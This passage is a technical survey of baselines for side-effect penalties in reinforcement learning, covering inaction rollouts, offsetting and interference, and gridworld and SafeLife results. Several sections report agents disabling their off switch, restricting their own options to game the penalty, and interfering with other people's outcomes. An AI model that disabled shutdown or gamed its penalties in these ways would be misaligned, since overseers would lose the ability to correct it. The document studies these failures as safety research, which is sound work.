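Suppose instead that the vase is rubbish on its way to a bin, and the owner wants the robot to clean the patch of belt underneath it. The robot has to lift the vase, and this time it should put it back. In both cases the vase would have broken without the robot, and the robot saves it by lifting it. But only the first owner wanted to keep the vase. Comparing with a baseline can show that the robot caused the vase to survive, but someone has to specify whether that was the goal.

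### When any act changes everything

Even when an agent's task is perfectly specified, small disturbances can cause problems if they grow. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger slightly alters the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, and a different person is born. A week or a century later, a world in which the agent did anything at all may have little in common with one in which it did nothing.

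Lindner and colleagues argue that this leaves no good setting for the penalty's weight, $\beta$. Suppose any action leads to a deviation of 0.9, and breaking a vase on the way raises it to 0.91. The task earns a reward of 50, going around the vase reduces that reward by 2, and the penalty applies once. With $\beta = 50$, the penalty for acting is about 45, so the agent does the task, but breaking the vase adds only 0.5 to the penalty, so the agent breaks it. For breaking the vase to add more than 2, $\beta$ must be above 200. The penalty for acting is then more than 180, which exceeds the reward, so the agent does nothing.

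They add that the problem is serious only if ordinary actions, such as moving, set off the chaos. If only firing a weapon does, little is lost when the penalty prevents the agent from firing.

Armstrong and Levinstein respond by comparing probabilities. The AI can't tell whether lifting a finger will cause a storm or prevent one, so the storm is about equally likely either way and adds almost nothing to $R$. This works as long as the AI can't predict such chaotic effects, an assumption that *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* states explicitly. An AI that predicts better finds more differences between acting and not acting, so its penalty rises. Armstrong counted this as a safety feature, because an AI that is cleverer than expected will tend to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues see it as a drawback, because an agent needs good predictions to avoid side effects, so making it worse at predicting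 would be the wrong way to fix this.

Some consequences are easy to predict without any physics. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that people might report the mere fact that the AI had acted, and that this news might influence economic policy or AI development. In that case, there may be no penalty weight at which the AI does something useful and still has a low impact.

Averaging over chance events also brings back a form of interference. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent in a room with a vase, where one time in ten a person walks in and knocks the vase over. They want the agent to leave the person alone when this happens, and to avoid breaking the vase when no one comes in. But if the agent sees the person coming and compares the room with an average over all possible outcomes, it has a reason to stop the person. The vase is intact in nine in ten of those baseline worlds, so the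 agent is penalized more if the vase breaks than if it doesn't.

For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare with one specific counterfactual, in which every chance event turns out as it actually did. They don't know how to do this outside a simulator, where a programmer can fix the random numbers. Chaos also undermines this kind of comparison, because the agent's own movements soon change what happens around it, so Lindner and colleagues recommend averaging over outside disturbances. A designer has to decide which chance events to hold fixed and which to average over, and the right choice may be different for a person entering a room than for the weather.

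### Two agents that each have no impact

So far the baseline has removed one agent from a world that otherwise goes on as before. Suppose two robots have orders to cut down an orchard, and each will finish the job if the other fails. If the first robot had done nothing, the second would have felled all the trees, so the first has almost no impact when measured against this baseline. The same is true of the second, so neither robot receives a penalty for destroying the orchard.

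People can act as the backup. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the wire failed, the designers would probably try again. The world in which the AI "never" started would then soon contain a running AI, which might do the same things. Even a disastrous plan could look harmless, since the disaster would happen in both worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest stopping the AI from taking such later attempts into account.

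For several AIs, Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each one indifferent to the others' existence and outputs. If each robot calculates its impact as though the other were off, it finds that the trees would have survived without it, so the penalty applies to both. They call this a patch for one problem, not a proof that there are no others.

In an example from their own work, the same assumption lets two AIs have a large joint effect. An asteroid is approaching, and a laser can deflect it if someone supplies two coordinates. One AI, Alice, calculates the first coordinate assuming that the other, Bob, is off, and Bob calculates the second assuming that Alice is off. The laser would miss with only one of the coordinates, so each AI expects to have little impact, but together they save the Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein offer this as a way to make low-impact AIs useful, as long as neither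 can observe that the other is on.

But the same reasoning applies when the result is bad. Two cleaning robots might each pour a different product down the same drain. The products are harmless separately but give off a toxic gas when mixed. If each robot assumes the other is off, neither expects any gas.

A baseline in which neither robot acted would penalize both for the gas, and either could avoid the penalty by not pouring. In the orchard, however, this baseline gives each robot the full penalty whether it helps or not, because the other will finish the job anyway. The penalty therefore gives neither robot a reason to stop.

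## Comparing with doing nothing for one step

A robot that built a footbridge ten years ago is still penalized for it under the initial inaction baseline, because the comparison always goes back to the start. The stepwise inaction baseline goes back only one step. It compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had taken the no-op in place of its last action:

$$s'_t = T_\varnothing(s_{t-1})$$

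The bridge stands in both worlds, so leaving it up costs nothing.

Turner and colleagues introduced this baseline along with attainable utility. Their penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\big|$$

where $\varnothing$ is the no-op. $Q_i(s, a)$ is the discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals: painting a chair, keeping the floor clean and washing the windows. After a no-op it could earn 6, 10 and 4 on them. If it kicks over the paint tin, it could earn 0, 2 and 4, so the penalty is $6 + 8 + 0 = 14$.

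The units of these rewards are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total the agent could earn after a no-op, here 20, and multiply the result by a weight $\lambda$. With their default $\lambda$ of 0.67, the penalty for kicking over the tin is about 0.47, compared with the reward of 1 that finishing the task usually earned in their experiments. An action that put every auxiliary goal out of reach would receive a penalty of exactly $\lambda$.

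*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar comparison. It subtracts a harm rate from the outcome of each action, and measures that harm against a reference action that the designer specifies or takes from a baseline policy. The reference action needn't be doing nothing. For a patient with an early-stage disease, the reference for surgery could be a less invasive treatment.

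### Why the agent leaves its work alone

An agent that does nothing gets zero penalty because its action is compared with doing nothing, so it has no reason to take the sushi away from the customer. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* gives this as one reason for using the stepwise baseline.

The agent also has no reason to offset, because the penalty applies to each change only once. In the example of the vase on the conveyor belt, the reward is 50 and the penalty is 2 per step of deviation. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent scored more by putting the vase back. Under the stepwise baseline, it loses 2 when it lifts the vase. From the next step on, the vase is already safe in the baseline, so leaving it there adds no penalty and the agent scores 48. Putting it back would be a new change, and if the penalty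 for that is also 2, the agent scores 46.

### Harm that arrives later

The one-step comparison can miss delayed harm. In an example from Krakovna's post, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is in mid-air and still intact, as it would be if the agent had held on to it. By the time it hits the ground, the agent's last action was something else, and skipping that action wouldn't have saved the vase, so the default outcome now includes the broken vase.

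Measuring what the agent can still do, rather than the condition of the vase, solves part of the problem. If the agent can't catch the vase after letting go, it can no longer return it to the balcony, and relative reachability counts that loss immediately. But these measures still miss harm that the agent could prevent but doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. At first the agent could still take the vase off, so no state has become unreachable. When the vase later falls, it also falls in the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty.

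Turner and colleagues found the same gap in their penalty. Suppose the designers will switch an agent off unless it disables the off switch in one of its first two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If it disables the switch at once, its total discounted reward for that goal can be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 with their discount factor of 0.996. If it takes the no-op, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so $Q(s, \varnothing)$ is 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down.

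The usual repair is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. For the vase on the belt, it works as follows:

1. The agent puts the vase on the belt. In the actual state the vase is now on the belt, and in the baseline state the agent is still holding it.
2. Starting from each of these states, a model of the environment predicts what happens if the agent takes the no-op again and again. In the first rollout the vase breaks after two steps, and in the second it stays whole.
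3. The deviation measure compares the two rollouts.
4. The agent receives the resulting penalty immediately, for the action of putting the vase on the belt.

Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single moment, the ninth time step. This is simple to compute but misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead combine all future moments. If $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ for some goal $x$, they replace it with a rollout value,

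$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x(s_{t+k})$$

where $s_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops. Suppose $V_x$ is 1 until the vase breaks and 0 afterwards, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent keeps holding the vase, the rollout value is 1. If the vase breaks after two steps, it is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$, a deviation of 0.81. If the belt is longer and the vase breaks after twenty steps, the deviation is only about 0.12. So the formula counts late harm, but an agent can still reduce its penalty by choosing a slower way to cause the same damage.

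Rollouts also require a model that predicts what happens when the agent does nothing. Turner and colleagues tested one agent without such a model, and at the default weight it disabled the off switch.

### An open door and a red light

An inaction rollout assumes that the agent will do nothing more. It penalizes the action that sets the harm in motion, but preventing the harm afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty.

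Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an agent whose task is to go to the store. It has to open the door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. They want the agent to close the door behind it.

The two rollouts differ when the agent opens the door, because the vase breaks if the agent then does nothing but survives if the agent never opens the door. The agent receives a penalty for the vase at this step, whatever it does next. Once the agent is outside, the wind will break the vase if the agent does nothing, so the broken vase is now the default and walking away adds no penalty for it. Closing the door takes an extra step, and saving the vase may itself count as a change from that default.

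Suppose reaching the store earns 50 points, the penalty for a broken vase is 10, and closing the door loses 1 point for the time it takes. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent scores $50 - 10 = 40$ if it walks away and at most 39 if it closes the door. The initial inaction baseline is a day on which the agent stayed at home and the vase survived. Under that baseline, the agent still scores 40 if it walks away, but 49 if it closes the door.

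Krakovna's post makes the same argument about the car that rolls towards a red light and a pedestrian unless it brakes. The rollout predicts the collision when the car accelerates, so the agent is penalized for it then. At the light, the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so the agent receives no further penalty for driving on and would probably receive one for stopping.

Changing the penalty weight does not fix this, because the car is penalized for accelerating whether it later stops or drives on, and stopping adds a further penalty. A high enough weight would keep the car from setting off at all, but no weight would make it set off and then stop at the light.

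Armstrong commented that the example shows a need for more information about meaning, since a pedestrian's death is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna disagreed. She wanted the baseline to encourage the agent to undo any delayed effects, including those on pigeons, and the deviation measure to give the pedestrian's death more weight because it eliminates more options. But she accepted that impact measures probably need some such information.

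### From stepwise to initial inaction

The door and the vase on the belt call for different penalties. If the agent is penalized only once for each change, it has no reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt, but it also has no reason to close the door. If it is penalized for as long as the world differs from the baseline, it has a reason to do both. Krakovna describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding undesirable offsetting. The starting-state baseline avoids this trade-off but introduces interference.

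In the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues proposed the stepwise baseline with rollouts. They wanted a penalty that caused neither interference nor offsetting, and this baseline avoided both in their tests. Krakovna's July 2020 post describes it as the baseline currently considered best, then argues against it. By October, Krakovna and colleagues were recommending the initial inaction baseline, because it reliably gives the agent a reason to prevent delayed side effects.

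In 2019 they treated offsetting as a fault to eliminate, but the door example convinced them that a baseline that removes every motive for offsetting also removes the good ones. They now rely on the task reward to protect the task's results, for instance by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact and not only for lifting it. They admit that a designer can't list everything the agent should not do, but think it reasonable to expect the reward to specify what the agent should do.

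This recommendation is based on the argument, not on an experiment. The gridworlds in the 2020 paper test for interference and for ordinary side effects such as broken vases and trapped boxes, but none contains a door to close or a rescued vase to put back.

Krakovna also suggests a hybrid for cases where the designer can't write such a reward. The agent uses the initial inaction baseline but resets it to the current state whenever it receives a task reward. After the agent is rewarded for lifting the vase, the baseline restarts with the vase safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. When the agent goes to the store, it gets no reward until it arrives, so the baseline still starts at home with the door closed, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

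The hybrid depends on rewards being rare and marking real completion. If the designer also gave the agent a small reward for getting out of the house, the baseline would restart with the door open. The hybrid also needs rollouts at each restart and at the end. Without them, the agent could set off some harm just before receiving a reward and leave it out of the comparison.

As a middle ground, Naiff and Goel suggest that the agent choose a plan for the next $\tau$ steps and compare it with doing nothing for $\tau$ steps. Over those steps, this is the initial inaction baseline, so the agent would close the door if the wind would otherwise break the vase in that time. It would also put the rescued vase back if it had time. Harm that occurs after the $\tau$ steps is not penalized, so a larger $\tau$ penalizes more delayed harm but allows more offsetting.

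### The Markov property

The stepwise baseline has the Markov property, meaning it depends only on the previous state and not on how the agent got there. Krakovna wants to keep this practical advantage.

Engineers want this because standard reinforcement learning methods assume it. Q-learning, for example, keeps one estimate of long-run reward for each state and action, and updates it whenever the agent takes that action in that state. This works if the same action in the same state always has the same prospects. Turner and colleagues proved that Q-learning with their stepwise penalty converges under the usual conditions on how the agent explores and how fast it learns.

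The initial inaction baseline lacks this property because it depends on how much time has passed. In the sushi restaurant, suppose the customer would eat the dish at step five. An empty belt is then a deviation from the baseline at step two but not at step ten. An agent that can't observe the time step would receive different penalties in what looks like the same situation. Adding the time step to the state solves this, but the agent then has to learn the value of each state separately for each step.

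Krakovna proposes two other ways around the problem. The designer could pick one state at random from the inaction rollout and use it as the baseline throughout. Or the agent could receive a single penalty at the start, based on comparing where its policy leads with where inaction leads. A reader objected that this penalty depends on the agent's whole policy, so it was unclear how it would make learning easier. Krakovna replied that the designer could choose a random number of steps, simulate both policies for that long and compare the results. She acknowledged that this requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout only requires predicting what happens under the no-op.

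### Agents that restrict themselves

An agent with a Markovian reward normally agrees with its later self about what to do, but Armstrong argued that agents with these penalties may not. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. The environment can exploit such an agent by taking reward from it and giving it nothing useful in return.

In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward $r$ the first time it stands on a blue button. Its one auxiliary goal gives a reward of $p$ for standing on a red button. If the robot moves from $n$ steps away from the red button to $m$ steps away, its penalty is $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$. It starts 7 steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 steps of the red one. A 46-step detour stays further away but takes the robot as far as 30 steps from the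 red button, which also changes how easily the robot could reach it.

Armstrong then lets the robot instantly block itself from moving south for more than 30 turns. This brings one penalty, because the robot has to go south to reach the red button and loses the ability to do so. It can then take the direct route without further penalty, because passing close to the red button no longer makes the button easier to reach. The table uses his formulas with $r = 100$, $p = 50$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and a block of 31 turns. The formulas add up the penalties without discounting them.

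| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | $r\gamma^8$ | $2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$ | −13.5 |
| Detour | $r\gamma^{46}$ | $2p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$ | −20.8 |
| Block, then direct route | $r\gamma^8$ | $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{34})$ | 6.3 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the robot goes to the blue button only if it can block itself first. The result depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, blocking itself for this long would leave the robot worse off than not blocking itself.

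This robot would never have gone to the red button, but it gives up that option because the penalty depends on what it could do. People, by contrast, usually restrict themselves to avoid a temptation, like a smoker who throws away the cigarettes.

Armstrong showed in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* that switching baselines doesn't remove the problem. The inaction and initial state baselines both compare the real robot with one that stays seven steps from the red button. The real robot can lower its penalty by making sure it could never reach the button in fewer than seven turns, however close it passes.

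Armstrong later traced the inconsistency to the deviation measure. Calculating attainable utility requires finding the best policy the agent could follow for each auxiliary goal, and that depends on which actions it will have. If the penalty depended only on states, such as whether a vase is broken, it would be an ordinary reward and the agent would gain nothing by removing its own options. Armstrong cautioned, however, that a designer can describe the blocked robot either as having fewer actions or as being in a new state where moving south does nothing. Under the second description the robot counts as consistent, although it behaves the same way.

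Shah similarly replied that the inconsistency appears because Armstrong's example keeps the restriction outside the model of the environment but lets it affect the penalty. If the model includes the restriction, as a variable that records whether the robot has blocked itself, the reward is Markovian again. But the reward then depends on that variable, so the robot still gains by blocking itself, which a designer doesn't want.

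*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* has the contract specify the no-op for each situation, so that an operator can't see the price of an action and then choose the no-op that makes it cheapest. Fixing the no-op in advance wouldn't stop Armstrong's robot, which keeps the same no-op but changes what it could do afterwards. A designer could stop it by calculating the penalty as though the robot could still move south, but the penalty would then measure abilities that the robot no longer has.

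## One case and several experiments scored under each baseline

The three baselines are easiest to compare when applied to the same behaviour. The case below is made up, and nobody has run it as an experiment. It takes place in a flat with a dish that somebody is about to eat and a door that lets in the wind.

### The parcel, the guest and the open door

A robot's task is to bring in a parcel from outside a flat, which requires opening the door. Inside, a guest is about to eat some sushi, and a vase stands in the hall. If the robot leaves the door open, the wind will later break the vase. The penalty counts how many of three facts differ from the baseline at the end of the evening: whether the sushi is still there, whether the vase is whole and whether the door is shut.

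The robot can choose between three behaviours:

- A: it brings in the parcel, closes the door and leaves the guest alone.
- B: it brings in the parcel, leaves the door open and leaves the guest alone.
- C: it brings in the parcel, closes the door and takes the sushi away before the guest can eat it.

At the start, the sushi is on its plate, the vase is whole and the door is shut. Under the starting-state baseline, A scores 1 because the guest has eaten the sushi. B scores 3 because the sushi is gone, the vase is broken and the door is open. C scores 0 because everything is as the robot found it.

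If the robot had done nothing all evening, the guest would have eaten the sushi, and the vase and the door would be unchanged. A therefore scores 0 under the initial inaction baseline, B scores 2 for the vase and the door, and C scores 1 for the sushi the guest never got.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot receives a penalty for each action, based on inaction rollouts with and without that action. Carrying the parcel changes none of the three facts, so only these actions count:

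| Action | Predicted end if the robot acts | Predicted end if it skips the action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Sushi eaten, vase broken, door open | Sushi eaten, vase whole, door shut | 2 |
| Close the door | Sushi eaten, vase whole, door shut | Sushi eaten, vase broken, door open | 2 |
| Take the sushi, with the door shut again | Sushi there, vase whole, door shut | Sushi eaten, vase whole, door shut | 1 |

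A adds up to 2 + 2 = 4, B to 2, and C to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The lowest score in each column below is the behaviour that the baseline favours:

| Behaviour | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the door, leave the guest alone | 1 | **0** | 4 |
| B: leave the door open | 3 | 2 | **2** |
| C: close the door, take the sushi | **0** | 1 | 5 |

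Each baseline favours a different behaviour. If all three behaviours earn the same task reward, changing the penalty's weight won't alter the order.

Changing the deviation measure can remove the robot's reason to leave the door open. Suppose the penalty counts only losses, meaning a broken vase or missing sushi that would be intact in the baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, opening the door still adds 1 to the penalty, but closing it and taking the sushi add nothing because both prevent losses. All three behaviours then score 1, so the robot has no reason to close the door either, and it will probably leave it open if closing takes any time. Under the initial inaction baseline, A and C now tie at 0 and B scores 1. The starting-state baseline still favours C.

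The case favors the initial inaction baseline because none of the three facts is part of the task. If the penalty also tracked where the parcel is, A would score 1 under that baseline. After collecting its reward, the robot could bring the score back to 0 by putting the parcel outside again before shutting the door. Under the stepwise baseline, putting the parcel back would add to the penalty.

Most hosts would want A. But suppose the sushi has gone off and will make the guest ill. None of the numbers change, yet the host would now want C, which only the starting-state baseline favours.

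### Three baselines in three small worlds

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained agents in three gridworlds, combining each of the three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability, which is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. The penalties also differed in whether they discounted distant states and whether they counted every change or only losses. There were eight versions for each baseline, or 24 penalties in all.

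Each agent learned over 10,000 episodes, exploring less over time and not at all in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the behaviour the researchers wanted and 0 is the behaviour they were testing for.

Two of the three worlds were the sushi restaurant and the vase on the conveyor belt. In the third, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, or take a slightly longer route and push the box aside.

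| World | No penalty | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: don't take the dish | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail; unreachability passes | All pass | All pass |
| Vase: don't put it back on the belt | 0.98 | All pass | Two versions pass, five fail, one is mixed | All pass |
| Box: don't push it into the corner | 0 | Relative reachability and attainable utility pass; unreachability fails | Same | Same |

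Unreachability passed in the sushi world only by accident. The agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't influence its choices. In the vase world, the initial inaction baseline passed with the two versions that ignored distance and counted only losses, which don't penalize the rescue in the first place. Attainable utility gave the mixed result, and Krakovna and colleagues think the agent probably hadn't finished learning.

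In the box world, the baseline made no difference. Nothing moves there unless the agent moves it, so the starting state and the initial inaction baseline are the same. The stepwise baseline is a different state but led to the same results. Unreachability failed under all three because, whichever way the agent pushes the box, it ends up on the other side and can't restore the baseline state. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

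An agent with no penalty did well in the sushi and vase worlds, so those worlds test whether a penalty creates a new problem. Only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents damage, and there the choice of baseline didn't matter.

### Five worlds and one fixed weight

Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern with attainable utility. They gave their agents a perfect model of each world, let them plan nine steps ahead and measured changes in the agents' ability to pursue 30 random goals. They used the same penalty weight, 0.67, with all three baselines.

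| World | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
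| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

In the experiments with the crate and the person, a penalty using any of the three baselines prevented the damage. So these experiments are better evidence for penalizing change at all than for choosing one baseline over another. The baselines produced different results only in the off-switch experiment and in the two worlds where an agent without a penalty already behaved well.

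Turner and colleagues also tested a relative reachability agent, which failed in Correction and Offset. It differed from their own agent in baseline, deviation measure and penalty weight, so the failures don't isolate the effect of the baseline. They expected relative reachability to pass in all five worlds with a stepwise baseline and a measure that counts gains as well as losses, but they didn't test that combination.

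### Adding a baseline and changing nothing else

Krakovna and colleagues report a cleaner test in their 2020 paper. They trained agents with their extra reward for future tasks, once without a baseline and once with the initial inaction baseline, and changed nothing else.

In this version of the sushi restaurant, the agent had to take a longer route to get the dish. The agent without a baseline still took it in every episode, and the agent with one never did. Both agents calculated the extra reward exactly. Krakovna and colleagues also tried estimating it with neural networks, which can handle larger worlds. Over 50 random seeds, adding the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

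In the other four worlds, the baseline had no effect. With or without it, the neural-network agents averaged 0.12 broken vases per episode, 0.22 boxes pushed into the corner, and 1.04 boxes left stuck in a puzzle with three boxes. Agents with no extra reward broke the vase and pushed the box into the corner every time, and left all three boxes stuck in the puzzle.

This is good evidence that, in worlds like these, the baseline stops interference and has little other effect. It doesn't help us choose between the two inaction baselines, because Krakovna and colleagues did not train an agent with the stepwise one.

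### The off switch

The experiments gave different results for the off switch. Krakovna's starting-state agents left it alone, while Turner's disabled it unless the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1. A weight that high is of little practical use, because in Turner and colleagues' trials with an agent that had no model of the world, it also stopped the agent from ever reaching its goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any other goal, which is penalized. The net reward for success is therefore $1 - \lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above 1.

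Under both inaction baselines, the result depended on whether the deviation measure counted gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability and attainable utility under the initial inaction baseline. With either measure, agents disabled the switch if only losses counted and left it alone if gains counted too. Turner and colleagues found the same difference with attainable utility under the stepwise baseline, and they penalize gains for this reason.

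Krakovna and colleagues have no stepwise results for this test because their method of calculating rollouts assumed a deterministic world. In another test world they mention, an interrupted agent gets stuck in place while the episode goes on, and the difference between counting losses and counting all changes didn't hold there. So whether a baseline is safe for shutdown also depends on how the agent measures change and what shutdown does to the agent.

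### Worlds that never settle down

Most of these gridworlds contain only one obvious side effect for the penalty to deal with. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses larger and less predictable worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for adding or removing living cells in certain places, and it can easily destroy green patterns unrelated to its task along the way. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

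A small disturbance can spread across such a grid, so comparing the final state with a single state in which the agent did nothing would say little. Wainwright and Eckersley compare two distributions instead:

1. They let the level run on for 1,000 steps from the state in which the agent left it.
2. They run the same level without the agent for as long as the agent's episode lasted, then for another 1,000 steps.
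3. For each run, they calculate how often each type of cell occurs at each place over the last 1,000 steps.
4. They measure how much they would have to move, add or remove to turn one set of frequencies into the other.

By this measure, an agent does little lasting harm by walking through a random yellow pattern, because the pattern grows back, but it can permanently destroy a fragile green one. The comparison is still with a world in which the agent never acted, so the measure applies the initial inaction baseline to distributions.

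For training, Wainwright and Eckersley used a much simpler starting-state penalty. The agent loses $\lambda$ whenever a cell departs from its starting value and gets $\lambda$ back if it restores the cell. They tested each agent on 100 levels per task and played each level ten times. The table gives results for removing unwanted cells, as a share of the maximum possible:

| Level | $\lambda$ | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns |
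|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| No spawners | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| No spawners | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| Spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty reduces damage and the agent does somewhat less work, which is a reasonable trade. With spawners, the penalty works very badly. The agent without a penalty left the yellow patterns more or less alone, since a change of about 0.1 is only noise from the random cells. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the change rises to 0.91 because the agent destroys new cells to keep the grid as it was at the start. This interference is much greater than taking one dish of sushi. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the agent hardly does anything.

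In another task, the agent only had to reach an exit. It succeeded in 64% of episodes without a penalty and in 6.7% with the penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$, and the penalty didn't reduce the damage to green patterns.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) compares a similar starting-state penalty with attainable utility under a stepwise baseline in four SafeLife tasks. In the three tasks without spawners, the starting-state agents earned less reward than the stepwise agents but avoided damage well, and did so better than the stepwise agents in two of the three. In the task with spawners, the starting-state agents usually earned no reward. The stepwise agents earned 111% as much reward as agents with no penalty and did 39% as much damage.

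This fits the idea that a starting-state baseline works in a static world. But the starting-state penalty counted altered cells, while the stepwise penalty tracked the agent's ability to pursue one automatically generated goal, so the difference in results may come from the measure as much as from the baseline. Turner also tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. Neither SafeLife study trained an agent with an initial inaction penalty.

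### How the experimenters decided which behaviour was best

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that research on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging performance. The experimenters therefore needed a separate standard for calling one baseline better than another, which they wrote themselves.

In the 2019 study by Krakovna and colleagues, each world had a performance function, hidden from the agent, that represented the designer's true preferences, including whether the agent did its task safely. Turner and colleagues gave an agent 1 point for reaching the goal and applied a hidden 2-point penalty for causing the side effect they had named in that world. An agent that did both scored −1, and one that did neither scored 0. In the off-switch world, 0 was the best possible score because the agent couldn't reach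 the goal without disabling the switch.

The sushi and vase worlds show how much the results depend on these hidden scores. In both, the agent can take an object off a conveyor belt. The hidden score counts taking the sushi as a failure and saving the vase as the goal of the task. The movements are nearly the same, but the scores differ because a hungry customer wants the sushi and the designer wants the vase. If the sushi had spoiled, a sensible designer would have written the opposite score, and the starting-state baseline would have passed.

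The 2019 study also used the hidden score to choose the penalty's weight. For every penalty in every world, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average score over the last 100 episodes. This makes the failures more convincing, since none of the eight weights produced the desired behaviour. The passes are weaker evidence because they show that a suitable weight exists, but the researchers needed the hidden score to find it. A real designer wouldn't have that score, and one who could write it down could use it as the reward instead of adding a penalty.

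In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight at which the agent could still earn the full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the neural networks. A designer could follow this rule without knowing in advance which side effects to look for.

SafeLife's score is complicated in a different way because it contains its own baseline. An agent trained with an initial inaction penalty would have been trained on something close to the test. Wainwright and Eckersley wanted researchers to use their measure only for testing, because agents trained on it would learn to satisfy the test without solving the wider problem. They thought every baseline had drawbacks for training and considered the best choice an unsolved problem.

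The results also depend on which worlds are tested. In the 2019 study, the stepwise baseline did best overall with relative reachability and attainable utility. However, relative reachability without discounting also passed in all three worlds under the initial inaction baseline when it counted only losses. In the parcel case, a loss-only measure gives the robot a reason to close the door under the initial inaction baseline but not under the stepwise one. If the study had included a fourth world with a door to close, the stepwise baseline would probably have failed there, and the initial inaction baseline would have come out ahead.

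A gridworld can show that a particular formula gives an agent a reason to do a particular thing. One example is enough to show this, and the result is useful because a more capable agent with the same formula would have the same reason. A gridworld can't show how often situations like the conveyor belt outnumber situations like the open door in the places where people will use robots. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues called avoiding these bad behaviours a bare minimum and not a complete solution.

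Turner later admitted that he had judged only informally that his method avoided side effects. He proposed a more formal test, in which the designers reveal the agent's true goal only after it has been acting for a while. The agent does well if it can still achieve whatever goal they reveal. This test replaces the list of forbidden side effects with a list of possible goals and their probabilities, which somebody also has to choose.

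### More recent work

The main comparisons of the three baselines date from 2019 to 2022. Newer studies tend to pick one baseline or measure side effects without naming one.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) tests language-model agents on 224 tasks in copies of workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar. It uses a starting-state baseline, comparing the software before and after each task to detect whether the agent changed or deleted anything unrelated to the task. This baseline is reasonable in an isolated copy because no colleagues are sending messages or moving meetings while the agent works. In a live office, the same comparison would attribute colleagues' changes to the agent.

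*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts an agent's change as collateral damage if it falls outside an explicit list of what the agent may alter. With such a list, an evaluator can separate the agent's actions from everyone else's without predicting what would have happened otherwise, but someone has to write the list for each task.

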